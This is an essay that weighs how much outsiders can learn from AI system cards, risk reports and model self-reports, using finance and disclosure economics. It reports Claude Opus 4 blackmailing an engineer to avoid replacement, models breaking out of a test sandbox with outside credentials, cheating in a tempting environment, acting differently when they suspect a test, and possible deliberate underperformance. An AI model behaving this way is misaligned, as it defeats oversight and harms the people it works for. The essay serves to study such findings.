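# How much outsiders can learn from AI developers' voluntary disclosures and models' self-reports

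## What developers and models disclose, and what makes a disclosure informative

AI developers, the companies that train and release AI models, publish a good deal about the dangers of their own products. They test a model before releasing it and publish the results alongside it. They report some of the problems that occur after release. They also ask models about themselves and publish some of the answers. Most of this is voluntary, though some laws now require parts of it.

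Customers, regulators, researchers, investors and citizens who have to judge a model cannot see the test logs, the training data or the developer's internal arguments, so they often have to rely mostly on the published account. People who have thought about the matter disagree sharply over how much that account is worth.

### The kinds of material

The central document is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards (some developers call it a model card). In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell and colleagues proposed that every trained model come with a standard record, so that people could compare models on ethics and fairness as well as accuracy. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes the proposal's nine sections, which include the training data, the evaluation data, the metrics and the ethical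 considerations. This original format was much shorter than today's and was meant to fit on a page or two, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021). Mitchell and colleagues gave two examples, a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. Each did one job, and a reader could more or less work out what might go wrong with it.

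That stopped being possible with general-purpose models. OpenAI published a system card for its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 and another for GPT-4 in 2023, and the word "system" reflected that the filters and usage rules around the model mattered too. The cards have since grown much longer. The one Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi). Other people now review the cards themselves. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, assessed the transparency and verifiability of that card rather than the models.

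In a risk report, a developer sets out how much danger it thinks its models pose and why it accepts that danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, makes eight claims about misalignment, which means that a model pursues ends its developer did not intend. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Claim 3 is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, and still unknown to Anthropic, is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the training actually used, and tests of the finished models. It concludes from two of these that such misalignment is "unlikely", and from the other two only that it is "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support "very unlikely" only if they are at least partly independent, and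 a model that recognises tests could undermine more than one of them at once. Anthropic lists that possibility among the report's limitations.

Incident accounts describe something that has already gone wrong, so most of the new information is in the details and the explanation. In its account of several cybersecurity incidents involving Claude, Anthropic wrote that each involved a single copy of the model, that Claude never tried to conceal what it had done, and that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out an attack. Developers write securities filings for investors, but anybody may read them. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, Form S-1, which describes the risks to its business, and it can face legal liability for misstatements.

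The last kind of disclosure is the self-report, which is what a model says about its own behaviour, knowledge, reasoning or internal states. Any user can get one by asking. Developers also collect them, and Anthropic's August risk report includes a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment of Claude. Fluency is not evidence that a self-report is accurate, so experiments are needed to find out which ones to believe.

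### One card, part by part

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model and a system card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

After summarizing the model's training, Anthropic reports tests under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards a model needs once it reaches certain dangerous abilities. In biology, Anthropic claims that the model falls short of a second, higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The evidence includes an exercise in which participants worked with the model on two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a section-by-section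 reading by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results. Each scenario had 16 participants, and 13 in one and 14 in the other said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders thought that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found the model poor at judging what was new. thezvi accepts Anthropic's decision but asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without an answer, readers learn something from the scores but rather little from Anthropic's conclusion that the model falls short of the threshold.

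The next threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic wrote that it did not believe internal use of the model was doubling its rate of progress. A few days earlier METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, had estimated that a later internal model produced a speed-up inside the company of about 1.9 times, and potentially as much as 3. thezvi cites a central estimate of 1.88 with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and argues that nobody can rule out a doubling on such figures. METR also tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 for the card and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate Anthropic's research. METR relied partly on Anthropic's own description of internal results.

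The day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, stating that it had met the policy's threshold because of what it expected from future models. The policy applies when the company observes "or expects" a certain acceleration, so this statement is compatible with the one in the card. But someone who had read only the card would have misunderstood where the company stood, and a few sentences in the investor filing would have corrected the misunderstanding.

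For misalignment, Anthropic starts from the chain of claims in the risk report and states what has changed. It says that covert capabilities are stronger, but not strong enough to break the argument, and that two of the supporting claims are weaker. Most of the other claims still stand. Anthropic rates the overall risk as "low". In its April risk report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, it had described the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". thezvi likes the format but worries that a developer could dismiss each small change in turn and keep relying on an argument that is no longer credible.

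In the cybersecurity part, Anthropic says the model cannot run complete cyber operations by itself, but also gives evidence that its abilities are rising. On a test of rediscovering 1,829 published software flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Some of the comparisons need care. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists scores on another cybersecurity test of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but according to a footnote, the two companies' scores come from different tasks. The part on safeguards includes scores for how the model handles harmful requests. Some are slightly lower than those of earlier models, but most remain very high.

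The alignment assessment comes next, and it covers what the model tends to do rather than what it is able to do. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and the model could solve most of them only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and the firm Frontier Design also tested Mythos 5.2 before release.

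Anthropic also reports that the new models said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic admits this evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic also looked for awareness that the models did not put into words. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined audit transcripts, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the suspicion was connected to something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card gives no real estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by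 how much.

The card also includes a model welfare assessment and the methods behind the benchmark scores. Outsiders can check the benchmark claims most easily, since a customer who doubts that Fable 5.2 writes good code can test it on a coding task. Customers can't rerun the 1,800 sandbox scenarios under the same conditions.

### When a report should change a reader's mind

A disclosure is informative if it would probably have read differently had the facts been different. A safety report is therefore informative if it would probably have read differently had the model been dangerous.

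The same sentence reporting no sign of a dangerous trait can be weak or strong evidence of safety, depending on how often dangerous models would also get that report. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has the trait, and the developer then reports finding no sign of it. Among 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe. Assume that every safe model gets this clean report. If 80% of the dangerous models would get it too, 80 of the 980 models with clean reports are dangerous, so the reader's estimate should fall only to about 8%. If 10% of the dangerous models would get it, 10 of the 910 models with clean reports are dangerous, and the estimate should fall to about 1%.

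In general, let p be the reader's first estimate, d the share of dangerous models that would get a clean report and s the share of safe ones. The new estimate is then

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × s).

Only the ratio of d to s matters. If the tests also raised false alarms about 20% of safe models, s would be 80%, the same as d in the weak case above, and the clean report would leave the estimate at 10%.

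Outsiders rarely know d, and several kinds of failure can lower it. A dangerous model may not show the trait in the test, perhaps because of poor elicitation, which means using tools, prompts and repeated attempts to bring out a model's full ability. The model may also hide the trait. In its August report, Anthropic considered the possibility that a model might deliberately underperform to improve its chances of release, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Finally, the developer may not publish what the test finds. If the tests catch 90% of dangerous models but the developer publishes only half of those findings, 55 of the 100 dangerous models still get a clean report. The estimate then falls only to about 6%, which is closer to the weak case than to the strong one even though the test is very good.

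The sandbox test behind the 3.1% figure can clearly produce unfavourable results, since Mythos 5 scored 39%. That makes the 3.1% much more informative, because many tests can't. But a model that recognises the test might score 3.1% and behave differently elsewhere, and an outside experiment provides some evidence for this concern. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs in an environment built to tempt it into cheating. The rate dropped to 7% when peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, 57% against 53%. peralice spent a couple of days on the experiment, used a single environment, and calls the work very tentative.

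Anthropic's own figures are somewhat reassuring. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had nearly the same score for hidden evaluation awareness, 36% and 35%, but their sandbox rates were 3.3% and 21%. Awareness, at least as Anthropic measures it, does not explain that gap, so something else about Opus 5.5 probably improved. However, the awareness scores come from a different set of tests, and they do not show in which direction awareness changed the model's behavior. The 3.1% figure is a reason to think better of Mythos 5.2, but not by as much as a fall from 39% seems to suggest.

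Length, truth and completeness are poor guides to how informative a disclosure is. Length is easy to mistake for candour, but readers learned more from the few sentences updating the S-1 than from many pages of the card. The day after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview in April, it removed a quotation that it had attributed to that model but that came from Claude Opus 4.6. That error had little bearing on the danger, whereas "we found no evidence of the trait" is true but uninformative if the developer barely looked. A developer could also publish every result of a test that all models pass, and readers would learn nothing. A heavily redacted report can still be worth reading if the results left in it could have come out badly.

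There are four main views of how outsiders should treat these disclosures. One, borrowed from finance, is that publishing a fact is enough, because somebody will find it and act on it, even if it is in a footnote. Economists who study voluntary disclosure add that readers may assume the worst about whatever is missing, because a developer with good news has every reason to publish it. Sceptics think the reports are too selective to rely on, because developers have so much freedom over what to test and publish. Others hold that evidence counts only if somebody outside the company has verified it.

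## The efficient-market case for relying on anything published, even in a footnote

People who buy shares in a large company rarely read its annual report. According to a theory that took hold in the 1970s, they lose very little by not reading it. Professional investors read the report and trade on what they find, which moves the share price. Everyone else can then rely on the price, even if the bad news was in a footnote. If the theory is right about company accounts, outsiders might also be able to trust that somebody else has read a 319-page system card for them.

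### How a footnote reaches the price

Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" the available information. The efficient-market hypothesis has three forms, which differ in what information prices are supposed to reflect. In the weak form, it is only past prices, so nobody can profit by studying charts. In the semi-strong form, it is all public information, including annual reports and earnings announcements. In the strong form, it also includes private information, so even insiders could not profit from what they know. Fama thought the tests then available had found no important evidence against the weak and semi-strong forms, and only limited evidence against the strong form. People who say that something is already priced in usually mean the semi-strong form. It is also the form that matters for disclosure, because it covers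 everything published, including footnotes.

William Beaver, an accounting professor at Stanford, drew the practical conclusion in a 1973 article called "What Should Be the FASB's Objectives?" The FASB, the board that sets American accounting standards, was then new and had inherited disputes over which of two methods companies should use. Beaver thought many of these disputes were trivial. He argued that if a company can report either figure at no extra cost, and readers can easily convert one into the other, it should put one in the accounts and enough detail in a footnote to work out the other. In his view, investors who never read footnotes don't need special protection, because the price they pay already reflects what the footnotes contain. Beaver still thought disclosure was important, since insiders can profit from whatever a company keeps to itself. By the same argument, an AI developer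 could put an awkward finding on page 200 of a system card, but could not leave it out.

Suppose a company has 100 million shares trading at $50 each, and a footnote in its annual report reveals that it will probably have to pay $200 million in a lawsuit, or $2 a share. An analyst at a fund reads the footnote, and the fund sells the stock short, borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Other funds do the same until the price is close to $48 and selling is no longer profitable. Someone who buys the next morning without having read the report pays about $48. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* describes the same process for good news, with competing traders bidding the price up until it fully reflects the news. It attributes efficiency to competition, relatively free entry and cheap information.

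A market can be efficient without every investor reading the footnote. Fama began with an ideal market, unlike any real one, in which trading costs nothing, information is free and everyone agrees on what it means. Such a market is obviously efficient, but Fama argued that a market may also be efficient without meeting these conditions, if "sufficient numbers" of investors have ready access to the information. Investors can even disagree about what the information means, as long as none of them consistently makes better judgments about it than those reflected in the price.

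Publishing a fact also helps more than waiting for the few people who know it to trade on it. Ronen (1974), in *The Need for Accounting Objectives in an Efficient Market*, made this point in favour of disclosure, though he was sceptical about letting the market settle accounting questions. An insider may lack the capital to correct a price quickly, and may misinterpret the information. Publication reaches many more people, some of whom will have the money or skill the insider lacks.

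### Measuring whether the news got through

Economists use event studies to check whether a piece of news reached the price. They estimate the return that the share would have earned anyway, usually from how it has moved with the whole market in the past, and subtract this from the return it actually earned around the announcement. The difference is the abnormal return:

AR = R − (α + β × Rm)

Here R is the share's return, Rm is the market's return over the same period, β is how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is the share's usual return when the market is flat.

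In the lawsuit example, let α be zero and β be 1.2, and suppose the market rises by 1% on the day the report comes out. The share should have risen by 1.2%. If it falls by 2.8% instead, the abnormal return is −2.8% − 1.2% = −4%. For a company worth $5 billion, that is a loss of $200 million, so the price reflects the full cost of the lawsuit. Someone who looked only at the raw fall would have put the cost at $140 million.

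One company's abnormal return on a single day doesn't prove much. If this share's abnormal return typically varies by about 1.5 percentage points from day to day, −4% is hard to explain by chance, but −1% would be unremarkable. Researchers therefore combine many companies and often add up the abnormal returns over several days.

Returns after the announcement are the better test of efficiency. Fama defined the excess return as z = r − E(r | Φ), where r is the return and Φ is the information available beforehand. If the price fully reflects Φ, the expected value of z is zero, and no trading rule based on Φ can beat the market. So if shares keep falling for months after bad news appears in a footnote, investors could have made money from public information, and the semi-strong form fails for that information.

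Fama acknowledged that all such tests have to assume a model of expected returns, so an apparent profit may only mean that the model is wrong. A price that does not move is also hard to interpret, because traders may have already known the news, thought it unimportant, or not read it. In the early research, prices often moved before companies announced their earnings, and some economists inferred that investors had plenty of other sources. Ronen replied that this was plausible for news about the economy or the industry, but much less so for events inside a single company, which outsiders could reconstruct only at great expense. An AI developer's test results are closer to those internal events.

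### Who pays for the reading

Ronen also noted that the theory depended on "super-analysts", whose trading would keep prices close to what shares were worth. These analysts have to be paid, and in 1980 Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed that this leads to a paradox. If prices revealed everything, a trader could learn as much from them as from the reports, so nobody would pay for analysts. But if nobody read the reports, prices would reflect none of the information in them, and reading them would become very profitable.

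In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, the market price reveals some but not all of what informed traders know. Some people trade for reasons unrelated to the company's value, so others can't infer all of that information from the price, and informed traders can still gain from having it. Traders keep buying information until the gain only just covers the cost. When information is more expensive, the price reveals less of it.

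To see how this could affect the lawsuit, suppose that one annual report in 50 contains a footnote of this kind, that reading a report carefully costs $5,000, and that a fund can sell 100,000 shares before the price moves. Each discovery earns the fund at most $200,000 but takes $250,000 of reading, so the fund won't look, and the shares will stay at $50. If the lawsuits were four times as expensive, each discovery would be worth up to $800,000 and the fund would start reading.

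This weakens Beaver's argument less than it might seem to. The price can fail to reflect a footnote, but mainly when footnotes of that kind are not worth the cost of searching for them, and it should still reflect large losses. However, this is reassuring only if readers can profit from what they find.

In 2002 Robert Bloomfield generalized the point about the effort of reading, predicting that the harder a figure is to extract from public data, the less completely the price will reflect it. This would explain why managers care so much about whether a cost goes in the accounts or in a footnote, which is rather puzzling if Beaver was right.

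In 2003 David Hirshleifer and Siew Hong Teoh looked instead at attention. Some investors never take in the footnote, and they trade too. In a simple version of the idea, the price is an average of what the two groups think the share is worth:

P = f × V₁ + (1 − f) × V₂

f is the share of investors who missed the footnote, V₁ is their valuation and V₂ is the valuation of those who read it. If 60% of investors missed the lawsuit, the price is 0.6 × $50 + 0.4 × $48 = $49.20, so it reflects less than half of the bad news. The attentive investors could push the price further down, but every additional short sale exposes them to more risk, and at some point they stop. Moving a fact from the footnotes to the front page can then change the price even though the same facts were public all along.

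Language models have since made reading much less work. CFA Institute's *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that the ability to process documents may no longer be scarce, and that investors may now gain an advantage by telling real patterns from false ones. If many AI systems trade on the same false signal, they can move the price and make the signal look correct for a while. Something similar could happen with system cards. Anybody can now get a summary of one for almost nothing, but if a thousand people use the same model to summarise the same card, they may all miss the same thing.

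### Footnotes against the accounts proper

Accountants say that a company recognises a cost when it includes it in the totals of its accounts, and discloses a cost when it mentions it only in a footnote. Beaver's argument implies that investors should react the same way to both, provided the figures are equally good.

This is difficult to test, because companies usually recognise some kinds of cost and only disclose others in footnotes. Davis-Friday and colleagues (1999), in *The value relevance of financial statement recognition vs. disclosure*, studied 229 companies that first disclosed an estimate of the non-pension benefits they would owe retired staff, and later recognised it. Zhang, in *Pricing Effects of Recognition versus Disclosure*, found that investors treated the cost of employee stock options more like an expense when the company recognised it. Most such research has found that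 investors give recognised figures more weight. But companies that choose to recognise a cost may differ from those that don't, and an estimate may improve between the footnote and recognition.

Michels (2012), in *Disclosure versus Recognition*, got around the problem by studying losses from fires, floods and storms. If a company's warehouse burns down just before the end of its accounting period, the company has to recognise the loss in that period. If the fire comes just after the period ends, but before the company has issued its accounts, the loss goes in a footnote and is recognised the following quarter. The date of the fire therefore determines whether the loss is first recognised or footnoted. Michels matched 77 footnoted losses with 77 recognised ones. The retailer Bakers Footwear, for example, put its losses from Hurricane Katrina in a footnote, while its match, Citi Trends, had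 to recognise its own. Michels then measured the abnormal return over the three days around the date when each company first gave a figure for its loss.

The share price fell by an estimated 10% or so for a recognised loss of 1% of the company's assets, but by only about 1% for a footnoted loss of the same size. The smaller fall was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Part of the gap may be an overreaction to recognised losses, since a one-off loss of 1% of assets should not normally take 10% off a company's value. But shares with footnoted losses also tended to fall at the next earnings announcement, when the loss entered the accounts, and this effect was weaker if at least one analyst followed the company. This suggests that investors had missed something the first time. Michels found no sign that the footnoted figures were less reliable. The sample is small, though, and the difference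 between the two groups at the later date was not significant.

Müller, Riedl and Sellhorn (2015), in *Recognition versus Disclosure of Fair Values*, studied 245 European property companies, which could put the market value of their buildings either on the balance sheet or in a footnote. On average, a euro of footnoted value added about 15 cents less to a company's stock market value than a euro on the balance sheet. The gap was 82 cents for companies with no outside appraiser and little or no analyst coverage, 67 cents for those with only an appraiser, and 27 cents for those with only analyst coverage. It disappeared for companies that had both.

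These figures are weaker than they look, because the 27 cents comes from only six companies with footnoted values, and the average gap appears only after correcting for the fact that companies chose the treatment themselves. They still suggest that Beaver's argument works when analysts make a footnote easier to use and appraisers make it easier to believe, since investors treated the footnote like the balance sheet where companies had both. Müller and colleagues also describe a study of leases in which investors treated footnoted and recognised obligations alike. Those footnotes were prominent, easy to process and as reliable as the accounts.

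Investors may also have a good reason to trust footnotes less. *The Impact of Recognition Versus Disclosure on Financial Information* (Clor-Proell and Maines, 2014) reports an experiment in which corporate controllers and chief financial officers estimated an uncertain liability. Those from public companies thought harder about the estimate, and biased it less, when it was going into the accounts rather than a footnote. They also gave higher estimates for the accounts, whereas Beaver had assumed that a company would publish the same figure in either place. Managers from private companies, who do not have to worry about the stock market, behaved the same way in both cases. A reader who finds an important number deep in a system card might therefore ask whether the developer took as much care over it as over the numbers in the summary.

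### Changes that nobody reads

Most of an annual report is text, and investors may be even worse at reading it than at reading footnoted numbers. A sales table usually shows earlier years' figures beside the current ones, but readers who want to know how the wording has changed since last year have to compare the two reports themselves.

*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) tested the efficient-market case on the quarterly and annual reports that American companies filed from 1995 to 2014. The average annual report became about six times as long over that period. An investor who bought the companies that had changed their text little, and sold short those that had changed it a lot, would have earned an abnormal return of 0.34% to 0.58% a month over the following year, or up to 7% a year. When only changes to the section on risk factors were counted, the return was as much as 1.88%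 a month, or more than 22% a year. Share prices showed essentially no reaction around the day of filing.

One of the companies was Baxter, which makes medical products. In the report it filed on 23 February 2010, Baxter used the word "recall" 50% more often than it had the year before, and mentioned its Colleague infusion pump nearly three times as often. It had previously said that additional charges related to the pump were possible, but now warned of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The share price did not react. Two months later the *New York Times* reported that the Food and Drug Administration was tightening its rules for such pumps, and in early May it reported that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. The shares lost more than 20% in about two weeks.

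Earlier researchers had also noticed that prices no longer responded when companies changed their reports, and concluded that the reports had become less informative. Cohen and colleagues think investors have become less attentive. They cite an estimate that investors download the average company's annual report only 28.4 times from the regulator's website immediately after it comes out, although many investors get the reports from other services. Professional analysts seem to have missed the changes too, since companies that changed their reports later fell short of the analysts' forecasts.

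Changes in the text also predicted lower earnings and more bankruptcies. Those results do not depend on a model of share prices, so it is harder here than in most such studies to defend market efficiency by attributing the abnormal returns to a faulty model of expected returns. A better defence is that the price did eventually reflect the information. But it often did so only when news or earnings confirmed it, which is too late for someone who wanted a warning.

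EntreMed, a small biotechnology company, shows how much the prominence of news can matter. On a Friday in May 1998, its shares closed at about $12. That Sunday, the *New York Times* ran a front-page story about its potential cancer drugs, and on Monday the shares opened at $85 and closed near $52. They closed above $30 for the next three weeks, and other biotechnology shares rose as well. Yet *Nature* and several newspapers, including the *Times*, had reported the research more than five months earlier. Michels cites Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev's 2001 analysis of the episode as evidence that markets can react to old information when somebody redistributes it.

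Either the old price did not reflect a public fact or the new price gave it too much weight, and someone relying on the price could not have known which. This is one extreme case involving a small company, so it is weak evidence of how often such things happen. But since the article contained no new information, it is hard to explain the jump by anything other than attention.

### A few lines in the Claude Opus 4 card

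Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card of about 120 pages. One finding in its alignment section was that the model sometimes resorted to blackmail. In the test, Claude worked as an assistant at a fictional company and had access to emails showing that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when, according to the emails, the new system shared its values.

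News outlets picked up the story on the day of the release, and it soon spread around the world. One reader then went to the card for details, was surprised to find only "several lines", and complained in the comments on Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, replied that Anthropic presumably had not expected the finding to get so much attention.

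In June Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a much fuller account that explained the scenario and tested 16 models from several developers. Models from every one of those developers behaved harmfully in at least some cases, which suggested that the problem was common to many leading models. Readers who had seen only the card and the headlines could reasonably have thought that something was unusually wrong with Opus 4.

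The case supports Beaver less than it seems to at first. Anthropic put a finding in a few lines of a long document, and within a day people who would never open a system card had heard of it. The attention may well have encouraged Anthropic to publish more. But the finding spread through journalists rather than traders, and journalists look for stories that people want to read, such as a model blackmailing an engineer over an affair. Anthropic was also still a private company, so there was no share price reaction to show how much the finding mattered, and readers had to work that out from the coverage.

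News coverage can also give people a distorted picture even if every story is accurate. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, give an example in which a fifth of observations are 9 and the rest are 4, so the average is 5. If an audience sees as many 9s as 4s and averages them, it gets 6.5. The example assumes for simplicity that readers make no allowance for the overrepresented 9s, though real readers probably make some. But someone who learns about AI models mainly from headlines will still see too many unusual results.

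Less dramatic findings may matter more for judging whether a model is safe. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic did not rest its case for releasing Opus 4 on the alignment tests. Developers say they rely mainly on tests of dangerous capabilities, and one important change in that part of the card was easy to miss. In the card for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that models did so well on a biology test called LAB-Bench that it no longer considered the test a valid way to rule out danger. In the Claude 4 card, it did not mention this and stated only that its models were below the threshold. A reader could notice the omission only by comparing the two cards. *Lazy Prices* found that investors failed to make this kind of comparison, but Stein-Perlman made it and reported it in a footnote.

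The efficient-market argument assumes that careful reading makes money for at least a few people. A short-seller who found an omission in a company's accounts could profit from it, and the more serious the omission, the larger the profit. Some people, such as thezvi, read system cards very closely, but they gain an audience rather than a trading profit, and that audience does not necessarily grow with the importance of what they find. The argument also assumes a price that reflects what careful readers find. An investor who pays $48 for a share rather than $50 because of an analyst's work benefits without knowing that the analyst exists. There is no such price for an AI model's safety, so someone choosing a model has to find a person who has read the disclosures carefully and decide whether to believe them.

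## The case that silence speaks: the theory of voluntary disclosure

Even an efficient market can't tell outsiders about a finding that a developer never publishes, as Beaver accepted. But economists who study voluntary disclosure think that outsiders can learn something from the omission. If readers suspect the worst of a company that publishes nothing, the company has a reason to publish even fairly poor results. If the argument works for AI, outsiders can treat a missing system card as a warning, and nobody needs to force developers to report their safety tests.

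### How silence unravels

Two economists published versions of the argument in 1981. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure About Product Quality* treated disclosure alongside warranties, another way for a seller to back up a claim about quality. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* analysed a salesman who chooses what to tell buyers. The buyers expect anything he withholds to be unfavourable to the product.

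Suppose many firms each sell one AI model, and the models' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its own score and wants readers to rate its model's safety as highly as possible. It can publish proof of the score for free or say nothing, but it cannot publish a false score.

If no firm publishes, readers value every model at 50, the average. Every firm with a score above 50 can then do better by publishing. Once those firms have published, the silent ones range from 0 to 50, and readers value them at 25. Firms between 25 and 50 now gain by publishing too, which lowers the silent average to 12.5, and the process repeats. In general, if every firm above some cutoff c publishes, readers value the silent firms at c/2. A firm exactly at the cutoff would get c by publishing and only c/2 by staying silent, so it publishes as well. This holds for every cutoff above 0, so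 only a firm with a score of 0 has nothing to gain from publishing.

Economists call this unraveling. Firms can work out the whole chain in advance and all publish at once, rather than in stages.

The same reasoning applies to statements that are true but vague. If a firm proves only that its score is at least 60, a sceptical reader treats the score as 60, since a firm with 75 would have said so. System cards contain many such statements. When a developer reports only that a model falls below a danger threshold, under the theory, readers should assume that it falls just below. A sceptical reader should also ask where the threshold lies, as thezvi did about Anthropic's biology threshold.

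Unraveling happens only if readers can verify what a firm publishes and publishing costs the firm nothing. Readers must also know that the firm has the evidence, and assume the worst when they don't see it. Economists have been relaxing these conditions since 1981, and the results differ a good deal depending on which one fails.

### Costs, and firms with nothing to show

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure, such as the advantage that a company gives its competitors by publishing. Suppose that publishing costs a firm the equivalent of 10 points of safety. The firm at the cutoff must now be indifferent between publishing, which is worth c − 10, and staying silent, which is worth c/2:

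c − 10 = c/2, so c = 20.

Firms with scores below 20 stay silent, and readers value them at 10. A firm with a score of 18 would be left with only 8 after paying 10 to publish, so it prefers to stay silent. Silence still indicates a low score, but readers can no longer tell a firm with a score of 18 from one with a score of 2. The cutoff is always twice the cost of publishing, and at a cost of 50 no firm publishes.

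Readers also need to know how much disclosure costs. If the cost could be anything from 5 to 25, they can't tell whether the silent firms all fall below 10 or only below 50. An AI developer that withholds the details of a biology test may have the good reason of keeping them from people who want to build a weapon, or it may be using that as an excuse.

Ronald Dye considered a different problem in 1985. Some firms have no evidence to publish, and they can't prove that they have none. Let q be the share of firms that do have evidence. Firms without it are silent and have an average score of 50. Firms with scores below the cutoff can hide among them. The average score of all silent firms is then

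[(1 − q) × 50 + q × (c/100) × (c/2)] / [(1 − q) + q × (c/100)].

The top of the fraction adds up the scores of both groups, and the bottom counts the firms. A firm at the cutoff gets c if it publishes and this average if it doesn't, so the two must be equal. With t = c/100, this simplifies to

q × t² + 2(1 − q) × t − (1 − q) = 0,

and the positive solution is

t = s / (1 + s), where s = √(1 − q).

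If half of firms have evidence, s is about 0.707 and the cutoff is about 41. If nine in ten have it, s is about 0.316 and the cutoff falls to about 24. Even if 99 in 100 have it, the cutoff is about 9, and firms below it can hide.

As testing becomes more common, a silent firm is more likely to be hiding bad results. If half of 1,000 firms have test scores, 500 are silent because they have nothing to publish and another 207 because their scores are below 41. Readers who suspect a silent firm of hiding bad results would be right 29% of the time. If nine in ten firms have scores, 100 have nothing to publish and 216 are hiding bad scores, so readers would be right 68% of the time.

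In Dye's model, firms get their evidence by chance. An AI developer, however, chooses whether to run a test, which gives it another way to avoid bad news. If a bad result would force it to delay a release, or might count against it in court, it may prefer not to run the test. It can then say truthfully that it has found nothing.

### Claims that nobody can check

If readers instead could not verify a score, every firm would claim 100 and readers would ignore the claims. This is the extreme case of cheap talk, a statement that carries no penalty and cannot be checked. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still carry some information if the speaker and listener want nearly the same thing.

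A developer might want readers to rate its model 10 points higher than it deserves, but no more, because customers who expect too much will be angry later. It can then credibly say only whether its score is "low" (below 30) or "high" (above 30). Readers who hear "low" estimate 15, and those who hear "high" estimate 65, the midpoints of 0 to 30 and 30 to 100. A developer with a score of exactly 30 would like an estimate of 40. Both estimates are 25 points away from that, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Developers above 30 prefer to say "high" and those below prefer to say "low", so both are honest. Adding a third word would not work, because some developers would gain by using it dishonestly. If the developer wants to exaggerate by 25 points or more, readers can't learn anything even from "low" and "high".

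System cards fall between cheap talk and proof, because outsiders can check the benchmark scores but few of the safety tests. A developer that lies about a benchmark risks embarrassment or, in some cases, a legal penalty. Readers should therefore expect the vaguest and most flattering language in the parts that are hardest to check, and treat that language as closer to a vague claim like "high" than to an exact score.

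### Tests designed by the seller

A developer usually also designs the test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies this situation using the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both initially believe the defendant is 30% likely to be guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, while the prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth.

The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts 30 defendants in 100 if the investigation always finds the truth. But the prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty and 30 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then guilty with a probability of one half, which is just enough for a conviction, so the judge convicts all 60. The prosecutor doesn't lie or hide any results,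 and the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and draws the right conclusion from it.

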